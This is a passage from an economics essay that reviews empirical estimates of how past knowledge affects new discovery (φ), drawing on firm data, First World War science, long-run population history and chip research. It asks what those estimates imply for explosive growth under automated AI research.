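In his own tests, Herzer used TFP, employment to measure the number of products, and counts of full-time-equivalent researchers without interpolation. The data run from 1981 to 2014, with 34 observations for the United States and 500 for 19 other OECD countries, which he analysed separately.

In both samples, the share of workers who were researchers drifted upwards, but TFP growth did not. Researchers and TFP were cointegrated, but researchers and employment were not, contrary to the dilution model. These results favour φ below 1. They also count against the mixed model, in which employment should have been part of the stable relation with researchers and TFP.

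The table gives his estimates, with standard errors in brackets, and adds the φ that follows from r for an assumed value of λ.

| | United States | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.374 (0.012) | 0.168 (0.025) |
| φ as Herzer estimates it | 0.656 (0.091) | 0.930 (0.011) |
| λ as Herzer estimates it | 0.129 (0.034) | 0.012 (0.002) |
| φ from r, if λ = 0.5 | -0.3 | -2.0 |
| φ from r, if λ = 1 | -1.7 | -5.0 |

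Herzer makes a mistake in deriving his values for φ, which appear to show strong standing on shoulders. He derives them from the speed at which TFP returns to its long-run relation with the number of researchers. In the United States, 34.4% of any gap closes within a year, and he takes 0.344 to be 1 - φ. In the idea production function, however, this speed is 1 - φ multiplied by the growth rate of A. Herzer loses this factor by replacing the logarithm of the growth rate with the growth rate itself.

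With TFP growth of about 1% a year, restoring the missing factor makes 1 - φ equal to 34 and λ equal to 13. Doubling the number of researchers would then multiply the flow of ideas several thousand times, which does not happen in any research process. The likelier explanation is that TFP falls in recessions and recovers soon afterwards, so the yearly adjustment reflects the business cycle much more than discovery. The missing factor does not affect the estimates of r, because it scales λ and 1 - φ equally and cancels in their ratio.

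The American r of 0.374 is a little above the 0.25 to 0.32 from the longer series discussed earlier. The lower figure for the other countries probably understates the effect of research on the world's knowledge, because Herzer subtracted each year's average across countries before estimating it, which removes the progress they all share. The estimate therefore mainly measures the benefit a country gets from its own researchers beyond what every country gets.

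His conclusion also depends on measuring research effort by the number of researchers. When he used real research spending instead, the results supported neither theory. He blames the general price index used to adjust the spending, and he may be right, but most of the studies he criticises also rely on spending. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the number of researchers or the amount spent is the better measure of research effort.

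### How much dilution the American record allows

Dilution need not be complete to matter. If ω = 1 and the number of products grew by q% a year, q comes off the 4.3% annual growth of research effort in the earlier formula for the American data of Bloom and colleagues:

1 - φ = (0.8 + λ(4.3 - q)) / 1.65

At λ = 1, product growth of 1% a year, roughly the rate of American population growth, raises φ from -2.1 to -1.5. Growth of 3% a year raises it to -0.3. For φ to reach 1, the number of products would need to have grown by 5.1% a year, faster than American GDP. Dilution could therefore account for much of the apparent fishing out, but not all of it unless the number of products grew faster than the economy.

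Studying a single product tests the dilution model more directly, because new products elsewhere cannot dilute the research on it. The model predicts φ = 1 within each product, but most of the crop estimates discussed earlier are far below that. However, four crops are a small sample, and breeders may have divided their work among more varieties.

### If researchers multiply and products do not

So far, people have done the research and launched the products, so the numbers of researchers and products have both depended on population. Automation could let one grow without the other. The table shows annual TFP growth in both models if the number of artificial researchers doubles every two years and TFP growth starts at 1.5%. Both models use a λ of 0.5. The semi-endogenous model uses a φ of -0.8, the value that fits the American record at that λ.

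| Years | Researchers, as a multiple of the start | Semi-endogenous | Dilution, products constant | Dilution, products grow as fast as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 32 | 4.9% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 8.2% | 48% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 9.3% | 272% | 1.5% |

In the semi-endogenous model, growth levels off just below 10% because new ideas become harder to find, which offsets the extra research effort. The dilution model with a constant number of products has no such offset, so TFP after 20 years is almost 15 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times in the semi-endogenous model. If the number of researchers then stopped rising, growth would continue at 48% in the dilution model. In the semi-endogenous model it would fade, as Tadepalli notes for a fixed population of automated researchers.

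The difference is larger still if technology itself supplies the researchers. Let research effort rise by η% and the number of products by ν% for every 1% rise in A. Growth explodes if

λ(η - ων) > 1 - φ

With φ = 1 and ω = 1, this only requires η > ν, so any feedback that raises research effort faster than the number of products is enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that semi-endogenous models generally also produce explosive growth once the economy can reinvest its output in more AI workers. But with λ = 0.5 and φ = -0.8, η would have to exceed 3.6.

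Much then depends on whether the number of products grows. AI systems could also design and market new products, and dilution would then hold back growth even with φ = 1. A company that sets a million artificial researchers to work on a single AI system would be much closer to the case with a constant number of products.

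## Firms and scientists with more or less access to past knowledge

In national statistics, knowledge and research effort nearly always rise together. But at any given date, some firms and scientists can draw on much more knowledge than others, and outside events occasionally widen or narrow a scientist's access. Comparisons based on these differences are the best evidence that past knowledge helps researchers, but they are a poor guide to φ, which also includes the loss from easy ideas running out.

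### American firms with larger knowledge stocks

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated an idea production function for firms in the United States. In logarithms, such an equation has the form

log(new knowledge) = year effect + λ log(research labour) + φ_F log(knowledge stock)

Here φ_F is the percentage by which a firm's output of new knowledge rises when its knowledge stock is 1% larger. The year effect is a separate constant for each year, which controls for anything that affected all firms alike that year.

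Klüppel and Knott find that φ_F is positive, so firms with more knowledge produce more new knowledge. But the year effects decline, so research productivity has fallen, as it has in the economy as a whole, and neither the firms' knowledge nor their research labour accounts for the fall. They conclude that fishing out seems unable to explain it, and offer preliminary evidence for other causes.

That conclusion goes further than the equation allows. Most of what a firm's researchers know comes from outside the firm, and knowledge that every firm shares is by definition the same for all of them in a given year. Its effect therefore ends up in the year effect, together with everything else that changed over time. If φ_S is the effect of shared knowledge, the φ for the whole economy is

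φ = φ_F + φ_S

because economic growth raises the firms' own stocks and the shared stock together. Suppose φ_F is 0.3, shared knowledge grows by 1.5% a year and the year effects fall by 3% a year. If depletion of the common pool causes the whole fall, φ_S is -2 and φ is -1.7. If something else causes it, such as a shift towards research that only protects market share, φ_S could be 0 and φ would be 0.3. The declining year effects are thus just what fishing out in a common pool would look like, although other causes could produce them too. Porter and Stern's comparison of countries likewise often gave a positive effect of a country's own stock and a negative effect of everyone else's.

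Klüppel and Knott's second argument does bear on the common pool. The highest research productivity of any firm has risen over time. If the easy ideas were gone, one would expect research productivity to fall at the best firms too.

But a maximum can also rise because firms have become more unequal. In a sample of 1,000 firms whose log research productivity is normally distributed, the best firm is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.3, the ratio of the best firm's productivity to the typical firm's increases by a factor of 2.6. The typical firm could then lose 60% of its research productivity while the maximum still rose slightly. The rising maximum is therefore some evidence that ideas have not run out for every firm, but it is compatible with a good deal of fishing out.

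Like the estimates for countries with large patent stocks, the positive estimate of φ_F may be too high because unusually good managers or scientists raise both a firm's past and present output.

Patents show a different trend over time. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* follows the patenting of all American firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research input have risen on average, with no systematic decline in patenting after controlling for research inputs. If the number of patents per idea has stayed constant, φ for patents is roughly 0 or above, since a negative φ would have reduced patenting for given research inputs as the stock of knowledge grew. This gives no reason to expect φ to reach 1. Constant patents per idea is a doubtful assumption for the 1980s, when the American patent system changed and firms may have started taking out more patents for each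 idea.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, dispute that returns to research have fallen. They use Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. Between 1977 and 1991, factories whose owner spent twice as much on R&D as another firm in the same industry had about 0.7% higher TFP. Between 2008 and 2018 the difference was 1.3%. Assuming research loses 15% of its value each year, the gross annual return on the R&D stock rose from 8.8% to 23.5% between the two periods. None of these numbers is an estimate of φ, because the regression relates a firm's level of productivity to its own research, with no term for how past knowledge affects discovery, and year effects again remove whatever all firms share. But the study's explanation for the rise matters for φ. Ando and colleagues infer that innovations now become obsolete much faster, at a rate of at least 32%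 a year compared with 12% in the first period, because rivals replace one another's products. Private returns can then rise while the economy gains little, and TFP would understate the flow of new ideas, so a φ estimated from TFP would be too low. To raise that estimate from -2.1 to 0 (at λ = 1), however, TFP would have to miss more than nine tenths of today's new knowledge because of obsolescence.

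### Cell lines in open collections

When we compare firms, the better researchers may simply have more knowledge to start with. A more convincing test would change what researchers can use and measure the effect on their work. Biology provides a case because much of its knowledge is embodied in living material. A laboratory building on a finding about a certain cell line needs those cells and must be sure they are the right ones. Furman and Stern (2007), in *A Penny for your Quotes?*, note that producing knowledge does not guarantee that others can exploit it, and that without affordable access researchers have to repeat work already done.

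Biological resource centres are public collections that store such materials, check their identity and supply them to other laboratories. Scientists are more likely to deposit important materials, so comparing deposited materials with all others would not measure the centres' effect. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern 2011) therefore studies materials that moved into a centre from elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. It compares the change in citations to the articles linked to these materials with the change for similar articles whose materials did not move.

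After the move, later researchers built on the articles more. Since the discoveries and their quality hadn't changed, this is good evidence that access to old results matters. However, it can't be converted into an estimate of φ. A citation indicates that somebody used a result, but a biologist who switches to an easily available cell line may be neglecting another one, so the total number of discoveries could rise by much less than the citations to any one article.

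### Scientists cut off by the First World War

A much larger interruption began in 1914, when the war divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived late, and conferences admitted only one camp or did not take place. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of Central scientists, which prolonged the separation into the 1920s. The loss was serious for both sides, as scientists in Germany had received more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war.

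Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used publications in 160 leading journals to measure how the First World War affected citations. The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to the share that went to work from the scientists' home country. The more likely reason is that scientists did not know about the new work, since hostility should also have reduced citations to the enemy's pre-war papers, and those did not fall.

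To measure the consequences, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using annual data from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had depended on the enemy's research with fields that had not. For example, American biochemists had directed 32% of their citations of frontier research to the countries that became the enemy, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups experienced the war in the same country, so the difference between them should reflect the loss of German biochemistry more than the war's general disruption.

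After 1914, the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed as the biologists' did. Italian physicists, who had relied on the enemy's research more than almost any other scientists, published 55% fewer than scientists in a field that had cited only frontier research from home. The affected scientists also produced less work that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

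Iaria and colleagues also checked whether the war harmed these fields in some other way. Chemists worked on poison gas, for example, and scientists died at the front. The results hold when they leave out chemists, and when they compare only scientists in the same broad field and the same camp. Obituaries show no higher death rate among the scientists who had relied on foreign research. Before 1914, the fields that later lost access had been improving relative to the others, so an existing decline cannot explain the result.

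The American comparison gives a rough elasticity. If the biochemists lost 85% of the 32% and the biologists 85% of the 6%, the biochemists kept 23% less of their frontier research than the biologists did. Their 33% lower output then implies that a 1% loss of frontier research reduced output by about 1.5%. This is not evidence of a φ above 1, because the scientists lost recent papers and contact with the people who wrote them but kept the older literature. Their total stock of usable knowledge fell by much less than 23%, so the figure mainly reflects how valuable the newest work is to people at the frontier. Access to the best 1% of papers mattered about twice as much as access to the best 3%, and scientists with above-average output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest.

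### Why lost access cannot reveal fishing out

The deeper problem is that neither experiment changed how much of the field other people had already discovered. To separate the help that past knowledge gives from the loss of easy discoveries, let K be the knowledge that a researcher can use and D the depth of the field, meaning how much anyone has already found:

new knowledge = δ R^λ K^a D^(-b)

The exponent a measures how much usable knowledge helps, and b how quickly the field becomes harder as it gets deeper. When K and D both grow in step with A, the equation reduces to the usual one with

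φ = a - b

The war lowered K for American biochemists but left D almost unchanged, because German laboratories continued to make discoveries. Each discovery left one fewer easy result to find, whether or not Americans had read about it. Similarly, moving a cell line to a public collection makes it easier to use but doesn't change how many facts about cells remain undiscovered. Both studies therefore estimate something close to a and provide no information about b.

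φ can be positive or negative even when a is very large. With a = 1.5, φ is 0.5 if b is 1 and -2.1 if b is 3.6. Iaria and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the estimates from American productivity, but it contradicts the idea that φ is low because past knowledge is useless to researchers. If the estimate of -2.1 is right, old ideas help researchers a good deal, but depletion more than cancels that help.

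Measuring b directly would require the opposite experiment, in which equally knowledgeable researchers work in fields that earlier generations have explored to different depths. Such cases are rare. When a study follows one technology over several decades, K and D change together, so it can estimate only the difference a - b, but that difference is what matters for explosive growth.

### The burden of knowledge

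Learning what is already known also takes time. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who developed the semi-endogenous model) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can contribute. Innovators can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for invention, or master a narrower field, which means they need colleagues for problems that one person could once have solved alone.

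His data on inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors have become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Specialisation and teamwork are also greater in fields with a deeper body of knowledge. But age at first invention hardly differs between deep and shallow fields, which is surprising if deeper fields take longer to learn. In his model, people who enter a deep field narrow their expertise instead of extending their education, so the starting age can be similar across fields while it rises over time.

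Other changes could have produced some of the same trends. Universities may demand more qualifications than research requires, cheap communication makes teamwork easier, and expensive equipment has to be shared. The differences between fields are harder to explain this way, because longer degrees and cheaper telephone calls should have affected deep and shallow fields alike. Equipment is the exception, since deep fields may also need the most of it.

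The burden of knowledge is a different mechanism from fishing out, although both lower φ. In a fished-out field, good ideas are rare even for someone who already knows everything. Under the burden of knowledge there may be plenty of good ideas, but it takes longer to reach the point where one can find them. If each 1% of additional knowledge lowers the effective research effort of each person by c%, then

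φ = a - b - λc

The wartime study does not capture c either, because its scientists had finished their training and already held university posts by 1914. Someone who enters a field today can download almost any paper immediately. As Iaria and colleagues point out, the main barrier to access is now finding the frontier among the millions of papers that appear each year.

A rough calculation shows how large the burden could be. Suppose inventors once worked from age 25 to 65 and now start at 30, which shortens their careers by an eighth. If a project also now takes three people instead of one, and its result is no more valuable, new knowledge per researcher would fall by a factor of 3.4. In the American productivity data, it has fallen by a factor of about 12 since the 1930s, so even these generous assumptions leave a factor of 3.5 to be explained by fishing out or other causes. TFP also rose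 by a factor of about 3.4 over that period, so the assumed burden corresponds to a c of 1. Without the burden, φ would be -1.1 instead of -2.1 (at λ = 1).

The distinction matters for automated research because new copies of a trained AI system do not carry this burden. On the same assumptions, removing the whole burden would raise r, the returns to research, from 0.32 to 0.48. That is still short of the two thirds needed for explosive growth when machines do all the research but only a third of production. Removing the burden would raise r to that threshold only if the burden had cut each researcher's contribution about sevenfold since the 1930s. Automation might not remove all of it, because developers still have to train the original system on a growing body of knowledge, and copies that specialise will need to coordinate much as human teams do.

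## Population and technology over centuries

Growth accelerated for most of history. By the usual estimates, world population took more than 100,000 years to double in the Old Stone Age and less than 40 years after 1950. One explanation is a feedback loop in which better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. The strength of that acceleration puts a lower limit on φ.

### More people, more ideas

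Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built this loop from two equations. In the first, P people work a fixed amount of land, and s is land's share of income:

output = A P^(1-s)

Income per person is then A P^(-s), so at a given level of technology more people means less for each. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below. Income therefore stays near subsistence, and population follows technology:

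P is proportional to A^(1/s)

If s is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The second equation is the idea production function, with population as research effort. Putting A^(1/s) in place of R gives

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ + λ/s - 1)

Growth accelerates if φ + λ/s is above 1, which is the general condition for explosive growth with η = 1/s. With s = 1/3 and λ = 1, φ only has to be above -2. Growth could accelerate even if ideas got much harder to find, because each 1% improvement in technology raised the number of potential inventors by 3%.

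The modern American estimate of -2.1 is slightly too low to meet this condition. Changing λ does not help, because for any φ below 1 the condition is that the returns to research (r) exceed land's share of income (s), and r is about 0.3 in the American data for most values of λ.

Meeting the condition is also not enough, since the acceleration has to be as strong as the one in the data. In terms of population, the model implies

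growth rate of P is proportional to P^ε, with ε = λ - s(1 - φ)

With φ = -2.1, λ = 1 and s = 1/3, ε is -0.03, so the population growth rate would have fallen by about a fifth between 10,000 BC and the 1950s. In Kremer's data, the rate rose about 400-fold over that period.

### Whether A is the same in both eras

In Kremer's equation, A multiplies all output, as TFP does. But his simplest model has no capital, so its A also includes the effect of accumulated ploughs, barns and ships. A modern estimate that treats capital the same way has a φ of about -1.1, well above the threshold of -2.

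One can instead keep A as TFP and add capital to the old economy, as Kremer also does. The condition stays the same, but s becomes land's share of all income, including capital income. Kremer uses s = 0.1 as an example, which lowers the threshold to -9. He calls one third a generous estimate of land's share, because sharecroppers usually gave the landlord less than half the harvest and even very poor economies include work other than farming. The modern estimate is therefore close to the threshold only if land's share was very high.

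The two series also come from different kinds of evidence. Kremer has no output records for the distant past, so he cannot calculate TFP and can only infer technology, A, from population, as P^s, where s is land's share. World population rose 180-fold between 10,000 BC and 1750. If s = 1/3, technology improved by a factor of 5.6, but if s = 0.1, it improved by a factor of only 1.7, which is less than American TFP has risen since the 1930s. Erdil and colleagues warn that TFP estimates for agrarian economies can be biased if they neglect land. Kremer's model includes land, but nobody knows its share well.

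### World population since the Stone Age

Kremer's population series starts with 125,000 people a million years ago. It reaches 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Population grew by 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BC, by 0.6% after 1800 and by 2% in the 1960s. Kremer estimates ε at between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the period and on how he weights the observations, so the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people.

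The growth rate rose unevenly. Population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, when there were 50 to 150 million people, but by only 0.04% a year in the first millennium AD, when the population was larger.

An ε of 1 does not determine φ, because a higher λ can offset a lower φ. If a larger population did not speed up research at all (λ = 0), φ would have to be 4. Kremer rejects this because technology has doubled since the Second World War, which at φ = 4 would have raised its growth rate eightfold. He also rules out any φ above 1, since growth would then have accelerated at an increasing rate. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century but did not rise comparably in the twentieth. If φ is at most 1 and ε is about 1, λ must be about 1 or more. This conflicts with patent studies, which find duplicated research and therefore a λ below 1.

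To estimate both parameters, Kremer combines ε = 1 with the semi-endogenous formula for steady modern growth, λn/(1 - φ). With TFP growth of 2%, population growth of 1% and s = 1/3, λ is 1.2 and φ is 0.4. But the 1% is for the countries that do most of the research, while the ancient data cover the whole world. World population grew by 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1990, which gives a λ of 1.5 and a φ of -0.4, so whether past ideas appear to help or hinder new ones depends on which population is used.

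Kremer has better evidence for the link between people and ideas than for φ. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, had more advanced technology. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology did not depend on population, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the four surviving regions would rank by technology in order of size.

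The comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in soil and climate. The simple version of the model predicts only about a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that λ was zero.

### World output with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks that carry forward, so a plague or an early invention affects all later output. His preferred ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raised its growth rate by 46%. His ε for population alone is also about half of Kremer's.

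The fitted equation projects infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory assumes, not as a literal forecast. The equation fits two important periods poorly. Output grew faster than predicted between 1820 and 1913 and has grown more slowly than predicted since 1960.

Roodman converts his ε into a φ of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. He measures research input by the output invested in research, not the number of researchers, so the comparable modern American figure is -3.0 instead of -2.1. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years, but that there is no clear trend over the longer run.

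However, the gap comes largely from the conversion, which assumes that technology, capital and population all accelerate together, as they would shortly before an explosion. For most of those 12,000 years, income per person was close to subsistence, so Kremer's formula for ε is more appropriate. With λ = 1, an ε of 0.55 then implies a φ of -0.35 if land's share was one third and -3.5 if it was one tenth. If land's share was small, the φ implied by ancient growth is nearly the same as the φ estimated from modern American research.

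### Britain since 1620

Britain's records are good enough to follow the change from one era to the other. Madsen, Ang and Banerjee (2010), in *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth*, measured research effort by patent applications and reconstructed output before 1830 from wages and land rents. Output per worker grew 0.07% a year from 1620 to 1825, 1.28% a year from 1825 to 1890, and 1.49% a year after that.

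Patenting had surged since about 1750, long before living standards rose. Population growth accounts for the delay. It rose from about zero at the start of the eighteenth century to 1.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth, and more workers on the same land meant less output per worker. Madsen and colleagues estimate that from 1620–1760 to 1761–1850, more patents per worker raised annual growth by 1.6 percentage points, while faster population growth lowered it by 2.5. This is an example of Kremer's loop, with better technology increasing the population before it increased incomes.

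The estimated sizes of the two effects are doubtful. From 1760-1850 to 1851-1915, they add up to 3.3 points, but growth rose by only 1.1. Madsen and colleagues also overstate land's share of income by using agriculture's share of GDP, part of which goes to farm workers and equipment.

They do not estimate φ, but test whether φ = 1 with product dilution fits better than φ below 1. Growth was higher when there were more patents per worker, but not when the number of patents was growing faster, so they favour φ = 1. Patents per worker rose for almost three centuries and levelled off around 1890. With φ = 1, that would make growth accelerate and then hold steady, without any feedback from population.

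But complete dilution requires patents and the workforce to rise by the same percentage in the long run, and in Britain each 1% rise in the workforce went with 2.2% to 3.3% more patents. Patents are also an odd measure of effort because they count successful inventions. A link between patents and growth mainly shows that inventions raise output, and is little evidence of how old inventions affect the search for new ones. There were so few patents in the seventeenth century that a handful of trivial ones could distort the series.

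### One φ for both eras

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Richer parents had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more potential inventors.

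Growth can shift from accelerating to steady without any change in φ if population growth stops depending on technology. While the two were linked, faster progress also made the number of potential inventors grow faster, which outweighed the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Without that link, growth settles at the constant semi-endogenous rate. Any φ between 1 - λ/s and 1 produces both patterns. *Explosive growth from AI automation* counts this in favour of semi-endogenous models, since a single theory explains both ancient acceleration and the non-increasing growth of recent decades.

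Kremer's estimates overpredict TFP growth after 1950. With his φ of 0.4 and λ of 1.2, and world population growing by 1.9% a year, TFP growth would have risen from 2% in 1950 to about 2.8% in 1990, but no such rise occurred. Research effort also grew much faster than population, because a rising share of people became researchers, so a φ that fits the modern record has to be even lower than population growth alone would imply.

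The table shows the values of λ and φ that fit both eras at once. They come from combining the American data on TFP and research effort since the 1930s with either estimate of ε.

| Land's share of income | ε = 1 (Kremer) | ε = 0.55 (Roodman) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | λ = 1.4, φ = -3.2 | λ = 0.8, φ = -1.6 |
| 0.25 | λ = 3.2, φ = -7.9 | λ = 1.9, φ = -4.5 |
| 0.33 | λ = 8.8, φ = -22.5 | λ = 5.4, φ = -13.6 |

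With a land share of 0.1 and Roodman's ε, the values are believable, and the end of the population feedback is enough to explain the change. But almost three quarters of English workers farmed in 1600, so land probably received more than a tenth of income. With a land share of one quarter, λ must be at least 1.9, so doubling the number of researchers would almost quadruple the flow of ideas.

One way to reconcile the historical and modern evidence is to assume that research effort grew faster than population before 1800. Larger societies could support more scholars and specialised craftsmen, and the economist Simon Kuznets argued that people in cities learn more from one another. If effort grew as population to the power 1.5, Roodman's ε and a land share of one quarter fit the modern data with λ = 0.8 and φ = -1.5. The share of effort devoted to new ideas would then have risen about 13-fold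 between 10,000 BC and 1750. That is conceivable, but there is no count of inventors to test it against.

### Reconstructed data and changing institutions

All of this depends on population figures that historians partly had to guess. The estimates before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, and many later ones come from Roman and Chinese censuses. Published totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that the historians borrowed from one another. Some also based their estimates on how many people the farming methods of the time could feed. Those estimates assume a link from technology to population, so they cannot confirm it.

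Income is even more uncertain. Roodman sets it at 400 dollars a year per person in 10,000 BC and fills most gaps before 1500 by assuming that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although Europeans are thought to have become richer after the Black Death. He uses error margins of 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Scaling the whole series down or up in line with these margins moves ε only between 0.49 and 0.62, but at λ = 1 and a land share of 0.1, that range of ε implies values of φ from -4.1 to -2.8.

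Kremer replies that random errors make the relation between population and its growth harder to find. Where historians filled gaps by assuming constant growth, that assumption also biases the data against his result. These points are a good defence of the claim that growth accelerated, but not of any particular value of ε.

Institutions changed as well. Property rights, patents, universities and printing may all have made each inventor more productive, which would raise δ, the constant in the idea production function. When Kremer ends his data in 1960, he finds signs of a break around 1800, and he suggests that social and economic changes may have raised research productivity. If δ did rise, estimates that hold it fixed count the resulting gains as effects of population and knowledge, so their values of φ are too high.

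Better institutions could change the estimate of φ substantially. Between 10,000 BC and the 1950s, population rose about 630-fold and its growth rate about 400-fold, which gives an ε of 0.93 and, with λ = 1 and s = 1/3, a φ of 0.8. If better institutions made inventors ten times as productive over that period, ε falls to 0.57 and φ to -0.3.

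## Computer chips

Chips are a single technology with an unusually clear record of progress, whereas whole economies mix thousands of technologies. Bloom and colleagues find a φ of about 0.8 for chips, compared with -2.1 for American TFP. The estimated returns to research, r, are about 5. Calculations like that of Davidson and colleagues multiply the automated share of each kind of research by its r, so this value gives hardware research the largest weight.

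### From Moore's law to φ

Bloom and colleagues measure knowledge by transistor density, the number of transistors on a chip. By Moore's law, this number doubles about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. They assume this rate held from 1971 to 2014. Over those years, research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8 and r is about 5.

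Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the American economy, where it fell by 5.1% a year, yet β for chips is only a fifteenth as large. This is because β measures the decline for each 1% rise in knowledge, not for each year. A doubling of density lowers research productivity by 13%, compared with 88% for a doubling of TFP, but density doubles every two years, while TFP takes about four decades.

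The yearly decline alone is not enough to estimate β. Whenever a technology grows at a constant rate, its research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever φ is. Bloom and colleagues suggest that effort rose so fast for chips because so many industries use them. Demand for better chips therefore grew quickly, which made the increasingly expensive research worth paying for.

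In absolute terms, ideas for chips did not get harder to find. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, makes the similar objection that needing 25 times as many researchers to double density again is unsurprising when chips are already 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. A φ of 0.8 is consistent with this because it lies between 0 and 1.

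Bloom and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns are much weaker for chips than for the economy as a whole. This conclusion depends on treating a doubling of chip density as equivalent to a doubling of TFP. If economists measured the economy's knowledge as TFP to the power 21, it would also grow by 35% a year, and its β would be 0.15, slightly lower than for chips. The choice of unit matters for explosive growth, however, because twice as much computation per dollar can run twice as many artificial researchers per dollar, whereas a doubling of TFP to the power 21 raises output by only 3%.

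### Which research counts

Density is easy to count, so most of the uncertainty about the historical estimate comes from research effort. Bloom and colleagues take the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers from around the world and convert it into research effort as they did for the whole economy. The firms include Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and earlier leaders such as Fairchild.

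Many of these firms also research other products, so Bloom and colleagues use patents to estimate how much of the spending was for semiconductors. Their narrow count does this for every firm. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so this count excludes most of Intel's recent research. The broad count includes all research by specialised chip firms and uses patents only to divide up the spending of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

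An earlier draft by Bloom and colleagues left IBM, AT&T and several other large companies out of its research series, and effort in that series rose 78-fold instead of 18-fold. The table shows what each definition implies at λ = 1 and density growth of 35% a year.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.86 | 7.3 |
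| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.81 | 5.1 |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Earlier draft, without equipment makers | 25-fold | 7.5% | 0.79 | 4.7 |
| Earlier draft, baseline | 78-fold | 10.1% | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| Earlier draft, Intel only | 1,265-fold | 16.6% | 0.53 | 2.1 |

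The differences come largely from the starting year. Intel did 2.7% of the research counted for 1971 in the earlier draft but only 0.4% in the later version, because the later total includes much more research by other firms. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of research often grow faster when a field is new, since they start from a lower base. The Intel rows are an extreme case, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971. Its engineers built on what much larger laboratories had already learned, so Intel's spending is a poor measure of the effort behind Moore's law.

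The later baseline is more credible because it includes the conglomerates, but it could still miss early research by universities, government laboratories or firms that left no accounts. If the true effort in 1971 was twice the estimate and the figure for 2014 is right, effort rose only 9-fold and r is almost 7. Ideas from outside the industry could bias the result in the other direction. Bloom and colleagues note that an advance in materials science, for example, would make chip research look more productive than it is. If these outside contributions grew over time, the true β is higher than 0.2.

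The assumption about duplication affects φ but not r. At λ = 0.75, research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, which gives a φ of 0.85, and r is still about 5. At λ = 0.5, φ is 0.9. As with smooth TFP growth, the chip data fit these values of λ equally well, because Bloom and colleagues treat density growth as constant. The data also fit a λ of zero, which would mean that density grew by 35% a year however many people worked on it. That is implausible, because chip makers treated the doubling of density as a target and are unlikely to have increased their research 18-fold if they could have met it with less.

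A slowdown in density growth would matter more. If growth fell gradually from 40% a year in 1971 to 20% in 2014, it would average 29%, and the decline in growth would add 1.6% a year to the fall in research productivity. β would then be 0.29, φ 0.71 and r 3.4. Bloom and colleagues are right that a slowdown would strengthen their case for falling research productivity, but it would also weaken the case for an explosion driven by hardware.

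A critic of the paper, writing in Asterisk, says Moore's law is perhaps its most compelling evidence. Under every definition in the table, φ is below 1 and r is above 2.

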